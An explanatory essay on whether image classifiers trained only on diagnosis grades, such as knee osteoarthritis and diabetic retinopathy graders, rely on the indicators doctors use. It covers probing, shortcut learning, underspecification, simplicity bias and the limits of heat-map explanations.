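# Do neural networks trained on diagnosis labels use the indicators that people use?

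## What does it mean for a network to use an indicator that people use?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a category or a score. In medicine, the image might be an X-ray or a photograph of the back of the eye, and the score might be the severity of a disease. Most such classifiers today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Researchers fit them to images that doctors have already graded. An image's grade is its diagnosis label, which records the doctor's verdict but not the signs behind it. Indicators are signs that people can name and use to judge a case.

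A network trained on diagnosis labels can agree very closely with doctors, but this doesn't show that it uses the same indicators they do. People who say that a network does or doesn't use these indicators often mean different things by "use". Knee arthritis is a convenient example for distinguishing these meanings because doctors have written down what they look for.

### What a doctor looks for in a knee

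Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint. Cartilage barely shows on an X-ray, so a doctor judges its loss from the gap between the bones, which shrinks as the cartilage goes. This is joint space narrowing. The doctor also looks for bone spurs (osteophytes), which are growths at the edges of the joint, and for sclerosis, a whitening of the bone beneath the cartilage. The Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957, turns these signs into a single grade. Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, call it the most widely used clinical tool for diagnosing osteoarthritis from X-rays, and reproduce the usual reading of the grades:

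| Grade | Bone spurs | Joint space | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no narrowing | none |
| 1 | possible | doubtful narrowing | none |
| 2 | definite | possible narrowing | none |
| 3 | moderate | definite narrowing | some sclerosis, possible deformity of the bone ends |
| 4 | large | marked narrowing | severe sclerosis, definite deformity |

A lot of detail is lost when a doctor grades a knee as 3. Two knees with that grade can differ in where the spurs sit and how far the gap has closed. A knee with clear narrowing and no spurs doesn't properly fit any grade. Doctors also disagree about grades, and in the studies that Kohn and his co-authors review, a coefficient of agreement between readers ranges from 0.51 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Some of that spread probably comes from researchers using different written descriptions of the same grades. So the label that a network is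 trained on is a compressed and noisy summary of the indicators.

### How a network learns from the grade alone

An X-ray enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers. The first layer of the network computes many weighted sums of neighbouring pixels and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. After tens of layers, the last one outputs a predicted grade, $\hat{y}$.

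Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a numerical grade it can be the squared difference between the prediction and the label $y$:

$$L = (\hat{y} - y)^2$$

If a doctor graded a knee 3 and the network returns 1.4, the loss is 2.56. A procedure called back-propagation then works out, for every weight $w$ in every layer, how a small change in that weight would change the loss. The training program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it:

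$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Then comes the next image, or the next batch of images, and the program goes through the whole collection many times. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, describe the same loop for a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

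This is end-to-end training. The program adjusts every step from pixels to grade and checks its output only against the grade. The loss has no term for bone spurs or the joint space. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 36,369 knee examples in which radiologists had scored ten indicators as well as the grade. Their standard end-to-end network was trained without the indicator scores. Its inner layers could compute any feature that helped to lower the loss. A feature is any property of the input that the computation responds to, whether or not people have a name for it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

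The retinal study shows that the people who build a network may not know whether it uses the indicators that people use. Gulshan's team trained a network on 128,175 images and tested it on two further sets, where it reached AUCs of 0.991 and 0.990. (AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Eye doctors grade this disease by its lesions, such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The network received only images and grades, with no definition of any lesion. In their methods, Gulshan and colleagues write that it "likely learns to recognize" the lesions anyway. In their limitations, they write that it may be using "features previously unknown to or ignored by humans", and that the exact features are still unknown. Both were reasonable guesses in 2016, and we can't tell from the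 network's accuracy which is right.

### Correlated, decodable, used

The weakest meaning of "the network uses bone spurs" is that its output correlates with them, so knees with spurs get higher grades. This would be true of almost any competent grader, because the scale itself puts larger spurs at higher grades. Even a network that measures only the width of the joint gap would give higher grades to knees with spurs, because spurs and narrowing tend to appear together in patients as the disease advances. Its grades would stay exactly the same if somebody painted the spurs out of every image.

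A stronger claim is that the indicator can be decoded from the network's activations. To test this, researchers freeze the network, collect its activations $h$ for many images, and train a simple model called a probe, typically a linear one of the form $Wh + b$, to predict the indicator from $h$. Koh and colleagues trained probes on their end-to-end knee network, and the predicted and true indicators had an average correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.84 for models they had trained to output the indicators.

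Although the network never received an indicator score, part of the 0.72 follows from its ability to predict the grade. The grade is a summary of the indicators, so anyone who knows the grade can already make a fair guess at the spurs, and activations that are good enough to yield the grade must hold at least that much information. Even in the gap-only network, a probe for spurs would do better than chance. Strictly speaking, an indicator that correlates with a network's output is always at least slightly decodable from its activations. To show more than this, a probe must recover the spurs better than the grade alone would, for instance by telling apart two knees with the same predicted grade, one with spurs and one without. The gap-only network would fail that test, even though its output correlates with the spurs.

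The strongest claim is that the network uses the indicator, meaning that its decision changes when we change the indicator, or the network's internal representation of it, and hold other things fixed. Decoding the indicator from the network's activations isn't enough to show this. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information that is left over from earlier processing and that later computation never uses.

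*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on an empty background, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. This kind of network cuts an image into square patches and carries a set of activations for each patch, plus one summary set from which it computes the answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single patch that contained a shape, with over 90% accuracy. Huang and Chang then ran the network on a picture with one shape and replaced that shape's activations with the ones the same shape had produced in a picture with two. Doing this in the final layers did not change the answer, so nothing later in the network depended on the count in those activations. In the middle layers, probes on the patches did poorly, yet the same replacement changed the answer from one to two.

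This result comes from toy images and a single network, and it concerns particular places inside that network. The network as a whole does use the count, since the count is its answer. But one case is enough to show that the decision doesn't necessarily depend on the count at a place where a probe can read it. The middle layers show that the decision can also depend on the count where a probe can't read it.

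In *Knee-xRAI*, Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) built a grader that receives a knee X-ray together with fifty explicit measurements of the joint gap, the spurs and the sclerosis. When they set the gap measurements to zero without retraining the model, the share of grade 4 knees it recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76% to 19%. By any reasonable standard, the model was using the gap measurements. When they removed the spur measurements instead, the model's agreement with the true grades hardly changed.

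It is tempting to conclude that the model ignores spurs, and I don't think the experiment supports that.

Zeroing the spur measurements only tests whether the model uses those measurements. The model still receives the whole X-ray and could pick up spurs from the pixels. The spur measurements also agreed poorly with the specialists' own scores (0.38 on average). Irfan and colleagues interpret the result as matching the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which they describe as dominated by narrowing. That description fits grades 3 and 4 better than grade 2, which the scale defines by definite spurs and only possible narrowing. An ordinary end-to-end grader has no separate measurements to zero, so researchers have to edit the image or the activations instead.

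### Faithful and plausible explanations

Doctors rarely run such experiments. If they get any explanation with the network's diagnosis, it is a highlighted region or a sentence of text. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the model's output.

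An explanation can easily have the first quality without the second. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces similar text to accompany a model's decisions. Nothing ties this text to the computation behind the decision. If such a generator accompanied a knee grader, it might print "marked narrowing with large osteophytes" under a grade of 4. A doctor who found the narrowing and the osteophytes on the X-ray would trust the grader more, but would only have confirmed a statement about the knee. The grade may have come from something else, and if that misleads the network, the text can be just as convincing as before.

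Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation gives the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it.

Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right doesn't show whether it is faithful, that is, whether it describes how the network works. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could judge this by looking would already understand the network and wouldn't need the explanation. Explanations can also improve doctors' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve,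 although the highlights don't describe how the system works.

They also doubt that any explanation of a large network will ever be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies, so they want to judge whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Use should be graded too, because a yes or no would misdescribe a network that grades knees and depends on bone spurs to varying degrees. It might depend heavily on them when deciding between grades 1 and 2 and hardly at all between 3 and 4.

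For medicine, *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) puts faithfulness first and treats plausibility as important but dispensable. That ordering seems right for deciding whether to rely on a model, but a faithful explanation won't help at the bedside if no doctor can follow it.

### What depends on the answer

The features a network uses matter most immediately for how well it works at a new hospital. A network that grades knees by spurs and joint space has a good chance of working wherever arthritic knees look alike, but one that relies on a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change) does not. Gulshan and colleagues gathered images from hundreds of clinics with a range of cameras to reduce the risk that their network was picking up quirks of how the photographs were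 taken. Using varied images lowers that risk but doesn't show which features the network uses.

Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, note that radiologists usually can't follow an end-to-end model's prediction in terms of the concepts they use, which makes it hard to know when to trust it. It also makes errors hard to correct. Suppose a radiologist suspects that the network has mistaken a blemish on the film for a bone spur. An end-to-end network has no value labelled "bone spur" that she can change. Concept bottleneck models are meant to provide one by first predicting named indicators and then computing the grade from them.

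Scientists may hope that a network uses indicators that people don't. If it grades a disease well from a feature that doctors don't look at, that feature could be a new sign of the disease. Salahuddin and colleagues list the discovery of new imaging biomarkers among the reasons for studying these models. But a feature "ignored by humans" might be either a camera artefact or a real change in the retina that nobody had thought to look for, and the network's accuracy on data like its training data would look much the same in either case.

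## Why does training on a diagnosis label leave the choice of features open?

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, researchers usually replace the squared difference with a loss called cross-entropy. The network turns each image $x_i$ into a probability of disease, $p_\theta(x_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for all of its weights. The label $y_i$ is 1 for a diseased case and 0 for a healthy one, and the loss over $N$ training images is

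$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \ln p_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-p_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The weights affect the loss only through the outputs. Two networks that give every training image the same probability have the same loss, even if one measures the gap in the joint and the other responds to a tag in the corner of the film. Training programs often add a penalty that depends directly on the size of the weights, but it doesn't depend on whether a weight helps detect a bone spur or a tag.

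The labels still rule out many choices of features. If an indicator were the only thing in the image that predicted the label, any network that did well on new patients would have to respond to it. The choice is open because an X-ray can contain many things that predict the label, and the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the label, whichever of them it uses.

### A marker and an indicator

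Suppose that half the knees X-rayed at one hospital are diseased. A bone spur, the indicator, appears in 90% of diseased knees and 10% of healthy ones, so it matches the label in 90% of cases. Some films also carry a marker, such as a tag that staff attach on the ward for severe cases, and its presence or absence matches the label in 95% of cases. The spur and the marker are independent given the label, so among diseased patients, for example, spurs are equally common with and without a tag.

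Each piece of evidence then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of disease, or subtracts it. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of health.)

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{healthy})} = \pm\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \pm \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \pm\ln 9 \pm \ln 19 \approx \pm 2.20 \pm 2.94$$

The sign is plus where the spur or the tag is present and minus where it is absent. That gives four kinds of patient:

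| Tag | Spur | Share of cases | Probability of disease | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 43% | 0.994 | diseased |
| present | absent | 7% | 0.679 | diseased |
| absent | present | 7% | 0.321 | healthy |
| absent | absent | 43% | 0.006 | healthy |

Since 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the tag always determines the sign of the sum, so the best decision follows the tag. The spur changes only the confidence, which is 0.994 when the two agree and 0.679 when they disagree. This rule is right 95% of the time. At a second hospital, where staff attach tags at random, it is right 50% of the time, while a rule that uses only the spur is still right 90% of the time.

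Training worked correctly here. The rule is the best one for the first hospital, and training on a million more films from that hospital would only reinforce it.

A network that used the tag alone would also score 95%, so using the spur as well doesn't improve accuracy. It does reduce the average cross-entropy loss, from 0.199 for the best tag-only network to 0.119 for the best network that combines the two. Training therefore pushes the network towards including the spur, and a probe might well find it in the activations. Whether the network "uses" the spur, however, depends partly on what people do with its output. If the cut-off is 50%, painting the spur out of a film wouldn't change the diagnosis. At a clinic that sends everyone above 10% for further tests, a patient without a tag would no longer be sent, because painting out the spur would lower their probability from 0.321 to 0.006.

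Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, built a version of this problem from real chest X-rays. They chose training images so that 95% showed either a male patient with fluid around the lungs or a female patient without it. Their standard network reached an AUC of 0.79 on the ordinary test images and 0.46 on a test set with the link reversed. In a parallel experiment on retinal scans, they used an artificial image filter in place of sex, and the AUC was 0.99 on scans without the filter and 0.74 on the reversed set.

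The chest network also used the lungs, though. Its AUC was 0.79 on a test set where sex and fluid were uncorrelated, which it couldn't have reached using sex alone. Müller and Berens had also trained it to output the patient's sex, so it may have encoded sex more strongly than a network trained only on the diagnosis would.

### Why an indicator can go unused

In the worked example, the spur doesn't affect the decision because another feature carries more information about the label. This can be hard to avoid in real cases. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous. The ink is then evidence of their judgement, which may rest on things the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate predictor for such photographs has to respond to the ink.

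An indicator can also go unused because a substitute predicts just as well. The gap-only network would lose no accuracy by ignoring the spurs if they always advanced together with the narrowing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from genetics, where many variants are so closely correlated that one can stand in for another. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each with a different choice of stand-ins. On British test subjects, the predictors were about equally accurate. On subjects from other backgrounds, in whom the correlations between variants can differ, their accuracy varied much more, and a predictor's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

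Finally, an indicator may be hard to extract from the pixels. The network then learns easier features instead, even though the indicator would improve its predictions. This is the only case in which the network predicts less well than it could even on data like its training data. More images or a different training method might fix this.

These cases can look alike from the outside. The knee grader of Irfan and colleagues could do without its spur measurements, perhaps because the joint gap substituted for them or because the measurements were poor.

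### Many models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The statistician Leo Breiman had described this situation in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In later work, the Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

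$$\{\,f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon\,\}$$

Breiman's point was an observation about data analysis, not a theorem. Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues have argued since 2019 that when the set of about equally accurate models is large, it probably contains a simple model that people can read. Ordinary training may not find that model, so anyone who wants it may have to search for it. Even a readable model may not use the signs that doctors use.

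D'Amour and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, equal test scores don't guarantee equal behaviour on other data. The network has one hidden layer. Its first set of weights is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second set. As the numbers of inputs, neurons and training examples grow without limit, two networks with different random first layers have the same error on ordinary data, but their predictions differ nearly as much as that shared error allows. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, roughly tripled that error and barely affected the other network's. The proof doesn't connect the difference to anything a doctor would recognise, and a shift chosen to increase error is harsher than an ordinary change of hospital.

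In experiments closer to practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard full-sized image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the images. On ordinary test photographs, all of them scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

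They also trained ten networks to grade diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed, and tested them on a type of camera not in the training data. The AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, by more than the smaller number of images would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

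So the images and grades had not determined how these networks would handle images from a new camera. The experiment doesn't show which features any of them used, and ten seeds sample only a small fraction of the possible networks. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also points out that training, by definition, estimates error on one distribution of data, so it leaves performance on a different distribution open.

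### Can the images alone separate the indicators?

In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data can't guarantee that a network will represent different features separately, a property called disentanglement. A network could therefore learn to describe knees well without separately representing spurs and narrowing, which are different things in the knee. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the theorem in arguing for stricter standards of evidence in research on what networks compute.

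A small example shows why it holds. Let $z_1$ be the severity of the spurs and $z_2$ the degree of narrowing, and suppose that they are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures $u$ and $v$ are also independent and also follow the standard bell curve. Drawing $u$ and $v$ at random, converting them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$ and rendering the knee gives the same images with the same frequencies as drawing $z_1$ and $z_2$ directly. No number of images can therefore show whether the "real" factors are spurs and narrowing or the two mixtures. Locatello and colleagues proved that such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors, not just for bell curves.

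The theorem is compatible with networks learning separate indicators. They may do so because of their architecture or the way they are trained, rather than because of the images.

It also concerns learning without labels, whereas a diagnosis is a label. But one label adds only one constraint. If the grade depends on $z_1 + z_2$, that constraint singles out $u$, and a network can compute $u$ without representing spurs or narrowing separately.

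Richer data than diagnosis labels can do more to determine which features a network learns. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of examples in which some concepts have changed, and that provably recovers those concepts up to their order and scale. The guarantee doesn't help if two concepts always change together, and in arthritis, bone spurs and joint narrowing often do.

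### What tips the choice

Training is more likely to produce some of the networks that fit the labels than others, and one strong influence is how simple the features they use are. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces, or cuts, in the boundary that best separates the classes, with fewer cuts meaning a simpler feature. One cut is enough if all positive cases have high values of the feature and all negative cases have low ones, but six are needed if the two classes alternate in seven bands along the scale.

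In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a simple feature that could predict the label with 95% accuracy and many seven-band features that could each predict it perfectly. The networks reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data. Scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, while scrambling all the others had no effect. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the seven-band ones and reached 100%, so the original networks relied on the less accurate feature even though they had the capacity to learn the better ones.

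The same thing happened with images. Each had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or a truck in its bottom half, and either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could sort the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when only the vehicles distinguished the classes.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Their data has one straight feature and one three-band feature, and each predicts the label perfectly. Training puts nearly all the weight on the straight feature and leaves the weight on the three-band feature close to its random starting value.

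These are extreme results from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition of a feature. Nobody can yet count the straight pieces needed for a bone spur, so we can't use these results to judge whether a spur is simpler than a tag.

Part of the explanation may be how cross-entropy changes during training. For a diseased case, the loss pushes the network's output with a strength proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the network's current probability of disease. At the start, with $p$ at 0.5, the push is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised $p$ to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, so the network learns almost nothing more from that case about a slower feature that would also have helped. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*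 (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turn the idea into a theorem. Let $s_1$ be the strength of the stronger of two features and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0$$

so making the strong feature stronger weakens the final response to the other. The proof covers two classes and two slightly coupled features, in a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

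A ResNet-50 was trained to tell blond from dark hair in 162,000 pictures of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the pictures showed blond men, so sex was a useful clue to hair colour. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall, but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, its worst group. With a different penalty in the loss, designed to stop the learning of one feature from suppressing the learning of another, accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%. The pictures must therefore have contained signs of blond hair that the same kind of network could extract.

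Another of their experiments is weaker evidence for starvation. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images, while the shape matched it in only 75%. Standard training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on a test set with the colours reversed. But because colour matched the label more often than shape did, the best possible predictor follows the colour, just as the best knee rule follows the tag, so a network could fail this test even if no feature had been starved.

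In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two influences on which features a network uses. A feature's predictivity is how often it matches the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, they trained an 18-layer network on generated images of a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the class. When they enlarged the circle, the network relied on it more than the best statistical rule would, even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

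If that is also true for X-rays, a network is less likely to learn to use a bone spur at the edge of a joint than a feature that affects the whole image, such as the scanner's contrast.

Their theory gives a rule for which feature a simple network leans towards. With $a_i$ for how strongly feature $i$ is amplified in the input, and $\mu_i$ for a number that grows with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

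$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

In the paper's set-up, $\mu$ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The rule favours the worse feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the better one. The rule gives the direction of the lean but not its size, and its proof relies on several approximations and a very wide network with one hidden layer. The lean disappears in a purely linear network.

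Researchers still don't agree on how to measure availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) treats it as hard to define mathematically and uses a stand-in, the number of bits that a network must combine. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a measure of availability that rises when a shortcut correlates more strongly with the label. Such a measure makes it difficult to tell whether a network relied on a feature because it was available or because it predicted the label.

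### Texture, shape and the training images

The best-known difference between the features that people and networks use is that people rely more on shape to recognise everyday objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs), which are image networks that compute weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. The 1,280 test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's and 22.1% of a ResNet-50's matched the shape.

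They suspected that the training task was the cause, because texture might be enough to solve it. They tested this with a network that only uses patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Its five best guesses included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which destroys the original texture but mostly keeps the shape. When the small-patch network was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, that figure was 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time in the cat-and-elephant test. This architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but the original photographs did little to require it.

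Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the usual reading of this work. They object to forcing a network to choose between two conflicting cues, so they suppress shape, texture or colour and measure how much the network depended on it. By this test, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and newer architectures and training methods reduce that reliance considerably. The pattern also varies by field, and the medical imaging models they tested relied more on colour.

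Some of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used a picture crowded with copies of the object as its "texture", so a network that recognised one small bottle among many would count as using texture. Burgert and colleagues might call the same behaviour using local shape. The two tests also measure different things, since a network can lose a lot of accuracy when one cue is removed and still follow another cue when the two conflict. The claim that these older networks relied more on local detail than people do is probably safer than the claim that they relied on texture.

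### How much data does an indicator need?

A theory from 2026 puts simplicity and predictive power on one scale. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length has two parts, the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to correct its errors on $N$ training examples:

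$$\text{total cost} = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the complexity of model $p$, and $D(p)$ is the extra cost per example of using it instead of the true probabilities. A simple shortcut has a low $L$ and a high $D$. With few examples it gives the shorter description, but its errors add up, and a more complex and more accurate model takes over at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

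In the hospital example, leaving out the spur adds about 0.115 bits per film to the description of the labels. If a spur detector added 1,000 bits to the description of the network (an invented figure), including it would shorten the total description once there were more than about 8,700 films. The theory predicts that the network would respond only to the tag until that point and to both the tag and the spur after it, although its decisions would still follow the tag.

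Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small pictures of digits with added colours and watermarks. They varied how reliable and how complex these features were, trained networks on different amounts of data, and noted when the main feature changed. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, which is a strong result for a theory of this kind. However, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, while the theory predicts sudden switches. The pictures also contained a few cleanly separated features, which is seldom true of medical images.

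More data didn't always help. When the watermarks were complicated but highly predictive, the networks relied on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data, but with more data they relied on the watermarks instead.

### Do broad data and varied tasks favour human-like features?

Many of the experiments above use one narrow task and one source of data, often arranged so that a shortcut works. An optimist can reply that the problem lies entirely in this choice of tasks and data. Every new hospital, camera or task rules out some of the networks that did well on the earlier ones, so the remaining networks should use features that reflect the disease itself, the same features that doctors have found useful.

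In the hospital example, suppose that a fraction $q$ of the training films comes from the second hospital, where the tags are random. Across the whole collection, the tag then matches the label in $0.95 - 0.45q$ of cases. This falls below the spur's 90% once $q$ passes one ninth, or about 11%, and the best decision then follows the spur.

But the calculation assumes that the network can't tell which hospital a film came from. If it can, the best network uses the tag at the first hospital and the spur at the second, and we can't predict what it will do at a third. Marty and colleagues describe the same problem in their theory, where learning the signature of each source becomes worthwhile if the collection is large enough.

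Alongside their 50 copies of ResNet-50, D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger network that had first trained on a far larger collection of images. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, it scored 52.0% on average, against 25.9% for ResNet-50. On heavily pixelated photographs, it scored 55.5%, against 19.7%. The networks differed in size as well as in training data, so we can't attribute the improvement to the data alone. Marty and colleagues suggest that such pretraining could help because a network that has already learned a complex feature from other images doesn't have to learn it from the new ones.

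Better performance on strange photographs suggests that a network uses human-like features, but doesn't prove it. Chance also still affected the scores. Copies of the larger network that differed only in the final stage of training scored almost identically on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but their scores on photographs with very low contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

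The optimist's case is even weaker for medicine. Training on broad collections of photographs favors features that help tell cats from trucks, and there is no particular reason for those to include a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. The ten eye-disease networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained all started from ImageNet weights, yet they still diverged on images from the unfamiliar camera. Ten networks for skin conditions also started from ImageNet weights, and their accuracy on one of the darker skin types varied with the seed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), though D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

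## Do heat maps and written explanations show what the network relied on?

Diagnosis labels don't determine which features a network uses, so finding out requires examining the trained network. The usual tool is a heat map, a picture that marks the parts of an input credited with the output. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to discover that a classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training collection carried this tag, a line of text naming the source, and on those pictures the heat maps highlighted the text. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the problem had not shown up in the classifier's accuracy.

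The team then checked this by editing some pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it labelled the picture "horse". The classifier was an older type, not a deep neural network, but the same method works on networks. It passes the output score backwards layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each layer, until every pixel has a share.

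This case suited heat maps because the tag sat in a corner, away from the horse, so the location of the classifier's response was enough to identify what it was responding to. It is much harder to tell from a heat map whether a network is responding to a bone spur or to the whitened bone beside it.

### How a heat map is computed

The simplest heat map, a gradient map, uses back-propagation, as training does. A program runs the finished network on one image, takes the score $S$ for the diagnosis, and works out how $S$ would change with the brightness $x_i$ of each pixel:

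$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

It then colours each pixel according to $M_i$. If $M_i$ is 0.02, making that pixel one unit brighter or darker would change the score by about 0.02.

Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, describe two weaknesses of these maps. They are often speckled, because neighbouring pixels of similar brightness can have very different gradients. They can also miss an important feature, because a gradient measures only the effect of a small change. Suppose a network's score rises by one point for each millimetre of bone spur, up to two millimetres, and then stays flat. On a knee with a five-millimetre spur, the gradient is zero, although removing the spur would lower the score by two points.

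A variant called Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. As the spur grows from nothing to five millimetres, the gradient is 1 for two fifths of the way and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.4, and multiplying it by five millimetres gives the two points.

Grad-CAM, probably the most common method in medical imaging, works on one of the network's last layers instead of on the pixels. Such a layer consists of many channels. Each channel is a coarse grid of activations, $A^k_{xy}$, which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. The program first gives each channel a weight, the average effect of its activations on the score over all $Z$ positions:

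$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{xy}}$$

It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero:

$$M_{xy} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{xy}\Big)$$

Finally, it stretches the grid to the size of the image and lays the colours on top. In a ResNet-50 given images of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid is only 7 by 7. If the X-ray shows 14 centimetres of knee, each cell covers 2 centimetres. The smooth colours that the doctor sees come mostly from the stretching.

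### The right place, but which property?

The sum over $k$ discards how much each channel contributed, which is the information that matters most here. Suppose two networks have the same two channels, one for bone spurs and one for sclerosis. In a cell at the edge of the joint, the spur channel has an activation of 4 and the sclerosis channel an activation of 1. The first network gives spurs a weight of 0.5 and sclerosis a weight of 0, so the cell gets $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. The second gives spurs a weight of 0 and sclerosis a weight of 2, so the cell gets $2 \times 1 = 2$. The doctor sees the same colour in both cases and may well read it as "the network found the spur".

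Even a heat map fine enough to highlight a bone spur exactly doesn't show which feature of the spur the network responds to. It could be the spur's outline, its whiteness or the contrast that a particular scanner gives to bone edges.

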